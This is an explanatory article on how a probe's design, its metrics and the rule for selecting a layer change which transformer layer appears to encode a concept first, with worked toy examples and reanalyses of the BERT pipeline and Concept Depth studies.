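# How probe design changes which layer appears to encode a concept first

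## What a probe measures at a layer, and why "first" needs a definition

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a label from the internal activations of a larger neural network, whose weights stay fixed. The label might be a word's part of speech, the sentiment of a review, or whether a statement is true. Researchers usually train one probe per layer, compare the scores, and often conclude that the network "first encodes" the concept at a particular layer. People use such claims to explain how a network works or to decide where to attach a monitor for something like deception. But the layer they identify depends not only on the network but also on how expressive the probe is, its labels and training objective, and the rule for selecting a layer from the scores.

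### Layers, positions and activations

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of numbers called its embedding. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at each token position as a residual stream: a running sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the same picture as equations, which come down to this for position i and layer l:

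x(i, l) = x(i, l − 1) + attention(i, l) + feedforward(i, l)

The attention term is a weighted sum of values computed from the vectors at several positions, so it moves information from one token to another. The feedforward term works on one position at a time and contains a nonlinear step. Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

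In most probing work, an "activation" is one of these vectors x(i, l). The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token sentence produces 660 vectors, counting the embeddings as layer 0. That model is decoder-only, meaning it generates text from left to right. Each position in such a model can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole input.

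### Training a probe and drawing the layer curve

Linear probes on every layer of a deep network go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the broader practice of training classifiers on representations to 2015 work on static word embeddings, which have no layers to compare. Alain and Bengio run the network over a labelled dataset and save the activations h at one layer. They then fit a weight matrix W and an offset b so that softmax(Wh + b), a set of probabilities over the labels, puts as much probability as possible on the correct ones. They score the fitted probe on examples it was not trained on, then repeat the process for the next layer. They compare probes to thermometers because no gradient flows back into the network. The fitting problem is also convex, so it has no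 worse local optima where training can get stuck, and differences between layers don't depend on where the training started.

Their best-known result comes from ResNet-50, an image classifier. A linear probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the validation images wrong. The error was 94% after the first residual block and 31% after the sixteenth and last, with one very small increase in between. The method has barely changed since. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) fits a separate logistic classifier at each depth of the residual stream, with the embedding as depth 0.

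A plot of such scores against depth is a layer curve. A label is decodable at a layer if a stated kind of probe predicts it there well above a stated baseline. Both must be stated because, as Belinkov points out, the score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the network and its training data. Saying where a network "first" represents the class of an image also requires a definition of "first", since the ResNet-50 curve slopes down over sixteen blocks with no step.

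### Why "first encoded" cannot mean "first present"

The input to a network contains at least as much information about any label as any layer does, so "first" cannot usefully mean the first layer at which the information exists. Alain and Bengio explain this using mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), which is the number of bits by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about a label T, assuming the best possible use of R. By the data-processing inequality, if R' is a function of R alone, then I(T; R') ≤ I(T; R). Each layer's activations, taken over the whole sequence, are a function of the previous layer's, so information about the label cannot increase from one layer to the next. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of the savannah that may contain a lion. Whether it does is at most one bit of information, which the pixels already contain. They compare a picture of the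 lion with a raw hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump contains more information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion in time to run.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, studied BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. They argued that if no two sentences produce the same embeddings, one could in principle recover the sentence from its embeddings, so the two hold exactly the same information about syntax. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the assumption for decoder-only models. They showed that after random initialisation and any finite number of ordinary training steps, different prompts give different last-token states with probability one. They also compared 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs,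 and found no two that produced the same state at any layer of any model they tried. Their inversion algorithm reconstructed 20-token prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small without error.

Over a whole sequence, then, every layer contains as much information about any label as the input does. Information about part of speech, for example, is already present at layer 0. So a probe's failure at some layer does not show that the information is missing.

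The exception is that the vector at a single position can gain information with depth, which matters because most probes read a single position. Pimentel and colleagues use the example of "love", which is the subject of "love is blind" and the object of "greed can blind love". At layer 0, the vector for "love" contains the word and perhaps its place in the sentence, so no probe can determine its grammatical role with certainty. Once attention has copied in information from the neighbouring words, a probe may be able to. The theorem still holds because the vector at one position depends on many positions in the layer below, and their joint information limits what it can contain. In a decoder-only model, a position can't receive information from later positions, so the vector at "love" in "love is blind" contains nothing from "is blind" at any layer.

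For a single position, "first present" therefore has a meaning, but the layer it picks out tends to be uninteresting. In Llama-3.1-8B, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the last-token states of all their test prompts already differed after layer 1. The smallest distance between any two states was 0.001 at that layer and 0.620 at the final layer. The layer 1 states identify the prompt and therefore any label it determines, but a practical classifier might need extremely high precision to recover that label.

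### Usable information

What changes with depth is how easily a given kind of reader can get at the label. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned that idea into a quantity. Fix a probe family V, meaning the set of functions that the probe may learn, such as all linear functions followed by a softmax. Define H_V(Y | R) as the lowest average value of −log(probability given to the correct label) that any member of V can approach when it predicts Y from R. Define H_V(Y) in the same way for members of V that get no input and have to guess from the label frequencies. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

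I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

If V contains every possible function, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, computation can create usable information, which Xu and colleagues illustrate with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it until someone does the computation needed to decrypt the text.

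*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) made the link to probes explicit. Training a probe is a search through V for the best predictor, and the trained probe's average log loss on fresh data estimates H_V(Y | R). The paper also argues against using mutual information as the target. If each sentence is represented only by a unique number, those numbers have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representations do, even though they are a poor representation.

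The curve can rise because a layer can compute something that the probes in V cannot. Suppose layer l + 1 applies a function t to the activations of layer l. A probe f on layer l + 1 is then equivalent to the probe f(t(·)) on layer l. If V already contains that combined function, probing the later layer gains nothing. If V is the linear family and t is nonlinear, the combined function usually lies outside V, and a linear probe on layer l + 1 can make predictions that no linear probe on layer l could.

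Nothing forces the curve to go up, though. An image classifier's training pushes its last layer to make the image classes linearly separable, which may be why Alain and Bengio's curves are so smooth. A language model is under no such pressure to keep part of speech readable at the top, and in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, Hewitt and colleagues found that it does become less accessible in the later layers. (Some of that decline goes away under their conditional probing, which measures only what a layer adds to the word's own embedding.)

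### One network, two first layers

A network small enough to check by hand shows how much the choice of probe family can change which layer appears to encode a concept first. The input is two independent bits, a and b, at two token positions, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is a XOR b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The probe reads the last position, which is b's position. At layer 0, the vector there holds only b. In layer 1, attention copies a across, so the vector holds (a, b). In layer 2, the feedforward block computes the XOR and writes it to a third coordinate.

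Start with a linear rule at layer 1, which predicts 1 when w₁a + w₂b + c > 0. To get all four cases right it would have to satisfy:

- c ≤ 0, for a = 0, b = 0
- w₁ + c > 0, for a = 1, b = 0
- w₂ + c > 0, for a = 0, b = 1
- w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, for a = 1, b = 1

Adding the second and third lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, while adding the first and fourth gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no linear rule gets all four cases right. A linear rule can get three right. For example, a + b − 0.5 > 0 fails only when both bits are 1. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) attributes this classic limit of single-layer networks to Minsky and Papert (1969).

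A probe with two hidden units, u = max(0, a + b) and v = max(0, a + b − 1), can compute the XOR, because u − 2v equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four cases. The network's layer 2 can compute it with the same two units, and a linear probe after that layer only needs to read the third coordinate.

| Layer | Held at the last position | Mutual information with the label | Best linear probe | Two-unit nonlinear probe |
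|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b | 0 bits | 2 of 4 cases, 0 bits usable | 2 of 4 cases, 0 bits usable |
| 1 | a, b | 1 bit | 3 of 4 cases, 0 bits usable | 4 of 4 cases, 1 bit usable |
| 2 | a, b, a XOR b | 1 bit | 4 of 4 cases, 1 bit usable | 4 of 4 cases, 1 bit usable |

The first layer with a perfect score is layer 2 for the linear probe and layer 1 for the nonlinear probe. Both results are correct because the probes measure different quantities on the same network.

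The linear probe's result at layer 1 looks odd because it gets three cases right but finds no usable information. Usable information is measured with log loss, and when the four cases are equally common, a linear probe cannot do better than answering "50%" every time. Any weight on a that helps when b is 0 hurts at least as much when b is 1. A probe trained in the standard way would therefore learn to answer "50%" and never find the rule that is right 75% of the time. So even with the probe family fixed, the curve's value at layer 1 depends on whether it plots accuracy or log loss.

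As long as a probe family includes constant guesses, H_V(Y) is the entropy of the label. Enlarging the family then cannot lower the usable information at any layer, so the first layer to pass a fixed threshold either moves earlier or stays the same. This holds for ideal probes; with limited data, a large probe may overfit and score worse. Researchers have long disagreed about whether to use simple or powerful probes.

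Real activations are more complicated than two bits in a two-number vector. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that XORs of input features are often linearly readable in trained models, which have thousands of dimensions. In the paper's own toy network, the XOR is also linearly readable, but only with much larger weights than a single feature needs, so a penalty on large weights will tend to make a probe use the single feature instead. Calling a probe family "linear" is therefore not a full specification unless the penalty is also stated.

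### Decodable, computed, used

"The network encodes XOR at layer 2" could mean that the XOR label can be decoded from layer 2, that layer 2 computed it, or that the model uses it. A probe directly tests only the first.

If we extend the toy network to ten layers and layers 3 to 10 leave the third coordinate unchanged, a linear probe scores perfectly at every layer from 2 upwards, even though only layer 2 computes the XOR. The nonlinear probe also scores perfectly at layer 1, because it computes the XOR itself. A jump in the layer curve is better evidence of computation than a high score is, but even untrained layers can make a concept easier for a probe to read. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit classifier before training it, the error still fell from 8% to 2% across layers of random weights.

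Whether a model uses a representation depends on what later layers do with it. If nothing after layer 2 uses the third coordinate, erasing it would not change the model's output, even though the probe's score up to that point had been perfect. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish forming a representation from using one, and argue that a claim about either is well defined only for a named model, location, feature and dataset.

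The gap shows up in trained networks too. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports three variables that probes can decode from transformers trained on nested brackets: the nesting depth, a distance in the bracket tree, and the bracket currently at the top of the stack. Removing the directions for depth and distance barely affected performance, but blocking the attention link to the top of the stack destroyed it. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), probes decoded the model's estimate of its conversation partner's expertise best at layer 8, but injecting the corresponding difference in activations there did not change the model's behaviour. Effects began only near layer 36, so intervening at the probe's best layer would have been about 28 layers too early. The study used one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers probably will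 not carry over to other models.

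## Choosing the rule that turns a curve over layers into one layer

*Encoded Early, Used Late* reports layer 8 as the peak layer, where the probes scored highest. Other studies report the first layer to pass a threshold, the layer with the biggest improvement, or some average over layers. These rules can give layers that are far apart, even for the same curve.

### Common rules on an invented curve

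Suppose a probe for a two-way label scores 0.50 at layer 0, which is no better than guessing, and 0.55, 0.60, 0.80, 0.88, 0.90, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.89 at layers 1 to 8.

The onset layer is the first layer whose score passes a stated threshold. If any rise above layer 0's score counts, the onset is layer 1. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a fixed accuracy of 0.6, which would give layer 2. The threshold can also be a fraction of the curve's maximum, such as 95%, which is 0.8645 here and gives layer 4.

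The peak layer is the one with the highest score, and here layers 6 and 7 tie. The largest-gain layer is the one whose score rises most over the previous layer, which here is layer 3, with a gain of 0.20.

The expected layer is an average of the layer numbers, with each layer weighted by its gain. The gains at layers 1 to 8 are 0.05, 0.05, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.02, which add up to 0.39. So the expected layer is

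(1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.08 + 5 × 0.02 + 6 × 0.01 + 7 × 0 − 8 × 0.02) / 0.39 = 1.07 / 0.39 ≈ 2.7

Without the small drop at layer 8, the result would be 3.0. Changes at later layers affect the result more because the formula multiplies each change by its layer number.

The centre of gravity comes from a different kind of probe, which takes a weighted sum of all layers as input and learns the weights during training. It is the average layer number under those weights, so it can't be calculated from this curve. It may fall on a layer with no weight. For example, a probe with half its weight on layer 2 and half on layer 6 has its centre at layer 4. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) defines a similar-sounding "center of mass", which weights each layer number by the probe's accuracy at that layer. The invented curve has a center of mass of 4.5, but a flat curve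 at 0.50 would give 4.0, so this measure mostly reflects the accuracy expected from guessing.

| Rule | Layer on the invented curve |
|---|---|
| First rise above layer 0 | 1 |
| First score of at least 0.6 | 2 |
| Expected layer | 2.7 |
| Largest gain | 3 |
| First score of at least 95% of the maximum | 4 |
| Accuracy-weighted centre of mass | 4.5 |
| Peak | 6 and 7 |

All of these are valid choices. Someone looking for the layer that contributes most to encoding the concept would start with the jump at layer 3, while someone who only needs an accurate classifier could use any layer from 4 upwards.

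### How noise moves the onset and the peak

Noise in a real curve can also make the onset come too early, because some layer clears the threshold by luck. The usual guard is to require several layers in a row to clear it. But neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so a lucky score at one layer tends to carry over to the next few.

*One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on synthetic data with 65 stages and a weak signal that started at stage 20. With independent noise at each stage, a rule requiring three consecutive stages found the signal two stages late. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring stages, the same rule reported stage 1. Requiring five consecutive stages brought the answer back to stage 20, but answers across resampled datasets still spanned 22 stages.

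They also set the threshold by repeatedly shuffling the labels and refitting the probe at every layer. With 100 shuffles, each layer's threshold is its 96th-lowest shuffled score. Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the correlation between layers, so the shuffled curves show how often the whole rule fires by accident. On Boltz-1, a protein-structure model with 48 blocks, the three-stage rule fired on 12% to 17% of shuffled curves and the five-stage rule on 4% to 7%, against a target of 5%. A language model may need a different number of stages, but the same calibration would work.

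They learned little about Boltz-1 from the onset, because the real scores were above the threshold at all 48 blocks. They had also defined a second measure, the earliest layer to reach 90% of the total gain over the first layer. On the invented curve, that requires a score of 0.869, which again gives layer 4.

The peak is the highest of 48 noisy scores, so chance has probably raised it above the probe's true accuracy. Where the curve is flat, the peak's position is close to random. With 500 test examples, an accuracy of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.013, which is too large to separate layers 5, 6 and 7 of the invented curve, though comparing the probes example by example might separate them.

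Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, deal with this by reporting the peak layer, the earliest layer within one standard error of it, and the unbroken range of layers that reach at least 95% of the peak score. For the invented curve, the peak would be layers 6 and 7, the earliest layer within one standard error would be layer 5, and the range would be layers 4 to 8. Sometimes the range is too wide to single out a layer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) probed Qwen3-1.7B for five labels, and for one of them the near-peak range covered nearly the whole network, so the paper does not treat that peak as a finding about depth.

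### Two 2019 claims about BERT

The choice of rule mattered for probably the best-known claim about layers in a language model. In 2019, two papers concluded that BERT processes language in roughly the same order as a traditional software pipeline, with simple properties of the text in the lower layers and meaning in the higher ones.

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, trained a separate classifier on each of the 12 layers of BERT-base. Its input was one vector per sentence, taken from the special token that BERT puts at the start of every text. They used ten tasks:

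- two surface tasks: sentence length and which words the sentence contains
- three syntactic tasks: word order, the depth of the parse tree and the sequence of top-level phrases
- five semantic tasks: tense, the number of the subject, the number of the object, spotting a randomly replaced word and spotting swapped clauses

They concluded that surface information sits at the bottom, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top.

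Their table supports only part of this. The surface tasks peak at layers 3 and 4. The syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and the semantic tasks at 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12, so the syntactic and semantic peaks mostly overlap. Some of the peaks are also very small. Accuracy on tense stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to layer 12, and its maximum at layer 9 is 0.1 points above layer 7. The table also gives each score's margin over an untrained BERT. Choosing the layer with the largest margin would change the layer for subject number from 6 to 9, and the layer for object number from 7 to 1.

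Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, introduced the centre of gravity and the expected layer in the forms described above. They used the 24-layer BERT-large and eight tasks in which the probe sees only the vectors for one or two marked spans of text and has to label them. For each task they trained a probe on a mixture of all layers:

h = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s₂₄h₂₄)

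The vectors at each layer are h₀ to h₂₄, γ is a learned scale, and the weights s₀ to s₂₄ are positive and sum to 1. The centre of gravity is 0·s₀ + 1·s₁ + … + 24·s₂₄.

To get the expected layer, they trained a series of cumulative probes, the first with access to layer 0 only, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on. The gain at a layer is how much the score improves when that layer is added to the earlier ones. A cumulative probe can still use information that later layers have discarded, unlike the probes in the invented curve, which each read a single layer.

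Tenney and colleagues reported that both measures gave the same order: parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). But for many tasks the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They attributed this difference to shortcuts that let a probe guess many easy examples from early layers. A probe with access to layer 0 alone already gets 89% of part-of-speech tags right. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) points out that the mixing weights are learned from the training data, so they do not show which layers matter for unseen examples.

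The paper's claims are more cautious than its title. It describes the work as exploratory and shows that individual sentences can break the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first label Toronto as a place. They switch to the sports team only after they have identified Toronto as the thing being smoked, so a supposedly later step corrects an earlier one.

### What the reanalysis found

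In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu, Lu and Penn tested whether the expected layer and the centre of gravity follow the pipeline order across Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks. The expected layer correlated very strongly with that order (r = 0.933), but the centre of gravity correlated only weakly (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). The largest-gain rule produces hardly any order, because six of the eight tasks gain most at layer 1 and the other two within the first four layers. All three results come from the same model and tasks.

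Even the strong correlation has another explanation. If a task's gains all come at layer 1, its expected layer is 1. If they are spread evenly over 24 layers, its expected layer is 12.5, so a task can look deep just because its gains are spread out. Niu and colleagues measured how far each task's gains were from an even spread, and that distance correlated with the pipeline order almost as strongly as the expected layer did (r = −0.869). The data fit a pipeline about as well as they fit a network where syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information more evenly spread.

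Niu and colleagues also object to averaging layer numbers at all, because the step from layer 1 to layer 2 may not be the same size as the step from layer 20 to layer 21. They therefore tried a measure that uses only ranks, and it still correlated with the pipeline order (r = −0.793; the pipeline predicts a negative correlation). They call the pipeline claim "at best, inconclusive", which seems fair.

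Kendall's τ is a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. In Jawahar and colleagues' results, τ between a task's peak layer and its place in the pipeline was 0.596 over all ten tasks but 0.269 without the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content. Most of the apparent order came from those two being easiest to read in low layers.

Niu and colleagues then built their own probe, GridLoc, which learns how much weight to put on each layer and each token separately for every sentence. They trained it on BERT-base with 20 random seeds and 30 passes through the data per seed. The layer with the most weight varied a great deal:

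- **Between sentences:** its standard deviation ranged from 0.6 layers for tree depth to 2.4 for tense, the same task whose accuracy is flat from layer 5 upwards.
- **Between seeds:** on the word-order task, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another.
- **During training:** in one run, the weights did not settle until about the 15th pass.

Across all 600 combinations of seed and pass, the rank correlation with the pipeline was 0.503 with all tasks included and 0.134 without the surface tasks.

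In BERT, token positions were much more stable than layers. For most sentences, the probe put its weight on the same token at every layer, usually one that made linguistic sense, such as the verb for tense or the subject noun for subject number. Tree depth was the exception, as the probe favoured different kinds of words at different layers, with prepositions at layer 3.2 on average and nouns at 7.3.

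### Concept Depth and larger models

Later work on larger models also studied the order in which concepts appear across layers, but used different rules. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, trained linear probes on nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used nine datasets covering factual statements, sentiment and other judgements of tone, and reasoning. They concluded that models acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers, and that larger models acquire concepts earlier in the network.

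They define a jumping point as the first layer whose accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before. On the invented curve this is layer 1, whose accuracy of 0.55 is exactly 1.1 times the previous layer's 0.50. If layer 1 had scored 0.549, the jumping point would have been layer 3. A rule based on ratios is most sensitive near chance, where a small absolute gain is a large relative one.

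The paper's converging point is meant to mark where accuracy levels off. The printed formula takes the last layer whose accuracy is within 3% of the previous layer's. On any curve that levels off and stays level, this is the network's last layer, and on the invented curve it is layer 8. But the paper reports early converging points for tasks whose accuracy hardly changes across layers, which suggests that the authors computed the first such layer instead. On the invented curve, that would be layer 5.

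The layer where a concept first appears also depends on the metric. In LLaMA-7B, the first-layer probe for CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements, reaches an accuracy of 0.74, and Jin and colleagues count this among the tasks that models already understand in shallow layers. But the probe's F1 score, which combines the share of positive examples it finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, is only 0.03. A probe can get these scores by giving the more common answer nearly every time. Halfway through the network, accuracy has barely changed, at 0.75, but F1 has risen to 0.48, so the concept appears later on the F1 curve than on the accuracy curve.

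The claim about model size has not held up everywhere either. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) measured onset depth for a label based on how uncertain a model's answers were, in 24 combinations of model and task. The paper predicted that onset would come earlier in larger models, but the correlation was weak and could easily have been chance (−0.22, p = 0.30). In 12 of the 24 cases, the probe at the onset layer did no better than a simple classifier that used only the words of the prompt. An early onset may therefore reflect the prompt's vocabulary rather than anything the network has computed.

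### Whether harder concepts sit deeper

Some rules would make harder concepts appear to sit deeper even if every concept formed at the same layers. For example, halving every gain in the invented curve gives 0.50, 0.525, 0.55, 0.65, 0.69, 0.70, 0.705, 0.705, 0.695. With a threshold of 0.7, which Jin and colleagues use to judge whether a model has grasped a concept, the onset moves from layer 3 to layer 5. The layer with the largest gain, the expected layer and the peak layer don't change.

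Noisy labels alone could produce the difference between the two curves. If someone flipped a random quarter of the test labels, a probe with true accuracy a would score 0.25 + 0.5a on average, which turns the first curve into exactly the second. The concept would then appear two layers deeper, even with the same network and probe.

The grouping into easy and complex tasks in *Exploring Concept Depth* is also partly circular. Jin and colleagues call a dataset easy if probes do well on it in early or middle layers, so the finding that easy tasks show up early follows partly from the definition. They also measure difficulty independently, by how accurately LLaMA3-8B-Instruct answers the questions when asked directly, but this measure doesn't always agree with the grouping. CommonClaim is the third hardest dataset by that measure (56%) but counts as easy. StrategyQA, a set of reasoning questions,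 counts as complex, although the model does better on it (70%) than on the sarcasm dataset (66%), which counts as easy.

Changing the rule can even reverse the order in which concepts seem to appear. Among the six depths that Jin and colleagues list for LLaMA-7B, accuracy on all three complex tasks is highest halfway through the network. On three of the easy tasks, two movie-review datasets and a hate-speech dataset, it is highest at the last layer. Someone who compared peaks could conclude that simple sentiment is encoded in later layers than multi-step reasoning. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) similarly reports that in Gemma-2-2B, sentiment and toxicity consolidate in later layers, while truthfulness is strongest in the middle.

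A better test varies difficulty within one task. Jawahar and colleagues did something close to this when they probed each layer of BERT for whether a hidden verb should be singular or plural. The task gets harder when nouns of the opposite number come between the subject and the verb.

| Intervening nouns | Best accuracy | Peak layer | First layer at 95% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.7% | 8 | 2 |
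| 1 | 75.7% | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 58.7% | 8 | 8 |

Accuracy falls by 37 points and the peak stays at the same layer, while the layer picked by the threshold rule moves by six. With three or four intervening nouns, the peak is at layer 9, but accuracy there is only about 50%, so it is hard to say that the probe has located anything. The change in the threshold layer may still be real, since the harder sentences also have more words between subject and verb and may need more layers of attention to connect them. But these numbers support "harder is deeper" only for the layer where the score gets near its maximum, not for the layer where it peaks.

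Some evidence supports the claim under a rule that ignores the height of the curve. In the protein model, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues found that the group of proteins with the weakest peak score was also the last to reach 90% of its gain. They note that noise in the observed maximum carries over into this measure. The claim is plausible, but fixed thresholds can't establish it, and comparisons between datasets leave too many other differences uncontrolled.

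### Reporting regions instead of layers

Two 2026 papers by one author propose replacing the single layer with a region. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, starts from a curve that needs no trained classifier. At each layer he takes the average activation for texts that express a concept and for texts that do not, and divides the distance between the two by the typical spread within each group. A zone is the stretch of layers around one local peak of this curve, from the valley before it to the valley after it. Each zone also gets a score:

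score = (prominence / average separation) × (1 + C / average C) × √(width / number of layers)

Prominence is the height of the peak above the higher of its two valleys, and C is the share of all variation at the peak layer that lies along a single direction.

Henry found an average of 2.20 zones per concept in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the concept of temporal order has one peak at layer 4 and a taller one at layer 12. Reporting only the peak layer would leave out the first, so the whole curve is worth looking at. Zones are limited as a way to locate a concept, though, because together they cover every layer by design. A curve with a single hump, like the invented one, gives one zone that contains the entire network, as happened with causation in the 48 layers of GPT-2-XL.

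Zones don't remove the need for a rule, either. To compare concepts across models, Henry has to choose one zone for each concept. When he chooses the zone with the highest score, the typical rank agreement between a model's order of concepts and the average order is +0.05, or essentially none. Choosing the zone with the tallest peak raises it to +0.43 on the same activations. Henry reports both results, treats the first as primary, and says that none of the framework's seven advance predictions was confirmed. All the texts came from one language model, and a zone's score did not predict how much removing the concept's direction there mattered.

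*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measures how much a concept's direction changes between layers, which a curve of scores cannot show. It compares the direction that separates the two groups of texts at the start of each zone with the one at the end, using the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average over 493 pairs of model and concept was 0.285. Two estimates from separate halves of the data at the same layer typically have a cosine of 0.970, so noise in the estimates is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Two layers with equally good scores may therefore encode the concept in quite different directions, and a probe trained at one may fail at the other. The 0.285 average depends on how finely the method divides the network, because the direction has less room to rotate within a narrow zone.

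Henry suggested reading the concept at the "handoff layer" just after a zone ends, where the direction has settled. In 341 of 493 cases, removing the direction there weakened the concept at the final layer more than removing it at the peak did. But removing it at the handoff layer had a larger effect than removing it at other layers of similar depth in only 263 of 493 cases, about what chance would give. The advantage came from intervening later in the network, and the zone boundary itself added little or nothing.

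### What to report

It is most useful to publish the whole curve, including layer 0, with the metric and the chance score, so that readers can apply their own rule. If the text also names a layer, it should state the rule and its threshold, which the researcher should fix before looking at the results, as Rahimimovassagh and colleagues did. Comparing concepts requires at least one rule that does not depend on how high the curves go, such as choosing the first layer to reach 90% of the total gain.

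The layer the rule selects needs an error estimate separate from the one for accuracy. The simplest way is to repeat the whole procedure with different seeds and list the layer selected each time. Since the initial weights don't matter for a convex linear probe, the seed has to change the examples or the split between training and test data. Within each repeat, every layer should get the same split, as in Rahul and colleagues' study, so that differences between layers don't come from different examples.

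When the curve is flat at the top, the result is the range of layers in the flat part, and which of them scores highest is arbitrary. A fair summary of the invented curve would be that accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.91, the largest gain comes at layer 3, and layers 4 to 8 are all within 5% of the maximum.

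## Choosing how expressive the probe is

All the rules for picking a layer start from a curve, and a different probe would have produced a different curve. In the toy XOR network, the nonlinear probe reached a perfect score one layer before the linear probe did. Disagreements can be much larger in trained models. In GPT-2, one method places part of speech lowest in the network among five linguistic properties, and another places it highest.

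### Linear, low-rank, multilayer and subnetwork probes

A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the activations. With 45 labels and vectors of 1,000 numbers, it has 45,000 weights plus an offset for each label. A low-rank probe is a linear probe that first reduces the vector to k numbers and computes every label's score from those. A multilayer probe has a nonlinear step between its weight matrices. With one hidden layer, it computes softmax(W₂ max(0, W₁h)), where h is the activation vector, and how expressive it is depends on the number of hidden units.

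A subnetwork probe instead searches the model for a part that does the task. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) keep BERT's weights fixed and learn which of them to set to zero. They use gradient descent to train a mask over the weights, with a penalty for each weight left on, together with a small classification head on BERT's output.

| Probe | What a high score shows | What a low score leaves open |
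|---|---|---|
| Linear | A weighted sum of the activations separates the labels | The label may be there in a nonlinear form |
| Low-rank | A few directions are enough | The label may be linear but need more directions |
| Multilayer | A small network can compute the label from the activations | The probe may have too few hidden units, or may have trained badly |
| Subnetwork | Part of the model's own weights can do the task | The search may have missed a mask that works |

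A more powerful probe's high score may partly reflect what the probe learned during its own training. A common check is to run the same probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. On named entities, the subnetwork probe scored 87.9 on trained BERT and 30.8 on a fully random BERT, while a multilayer probe scored 84.8 and 53.3. The subnetwork probe therefore extracted more from the trained model and learned less by itself. The result for part of speech is less clear, because the subnetwork probe scored slightly higher on both the trained model (93.4% against 90.3%) and the random one (71.5% against 69.2%).

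Cao and Sanh's team also counted the surviving weights in each layer. These weights were concentrated in the lowest layers for part of speech, in higher layers for grammatical dependencies, and in still higher layers for named entities, the same order Tenney and colleagues had reported. When the team reset BERT's layers to random values, the surviving weights were spread evenly. But masking changes the activations, so the counts show which layers a pruned BERT needs, and the label could become readable at different layers in the intact model.

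### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. They start with a real task, such as giving each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, and build a control task with the same inputs and possible outputs. In the control task, they assign a random tag to each distinct word in the vocabulary. If "cat" gets the tag for past-tense verbs, every "cat" in the training and test data has that tag, whatever the sentence. They draw common tags more often, so the two tasks have similar label frequencies.

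Grammar doesn't help a probe on the control task. The probe has to identify the word from its vector and produce the tag assigned to that word. Even a probe that memorises perfectly can do this only for words in its training data and has to guess the rest. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

Their other real task is to find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. Sentences differ in length, so a fixed random position would not always exist. Each word is instead randomly assigned to choose itself, the first word or the last word.

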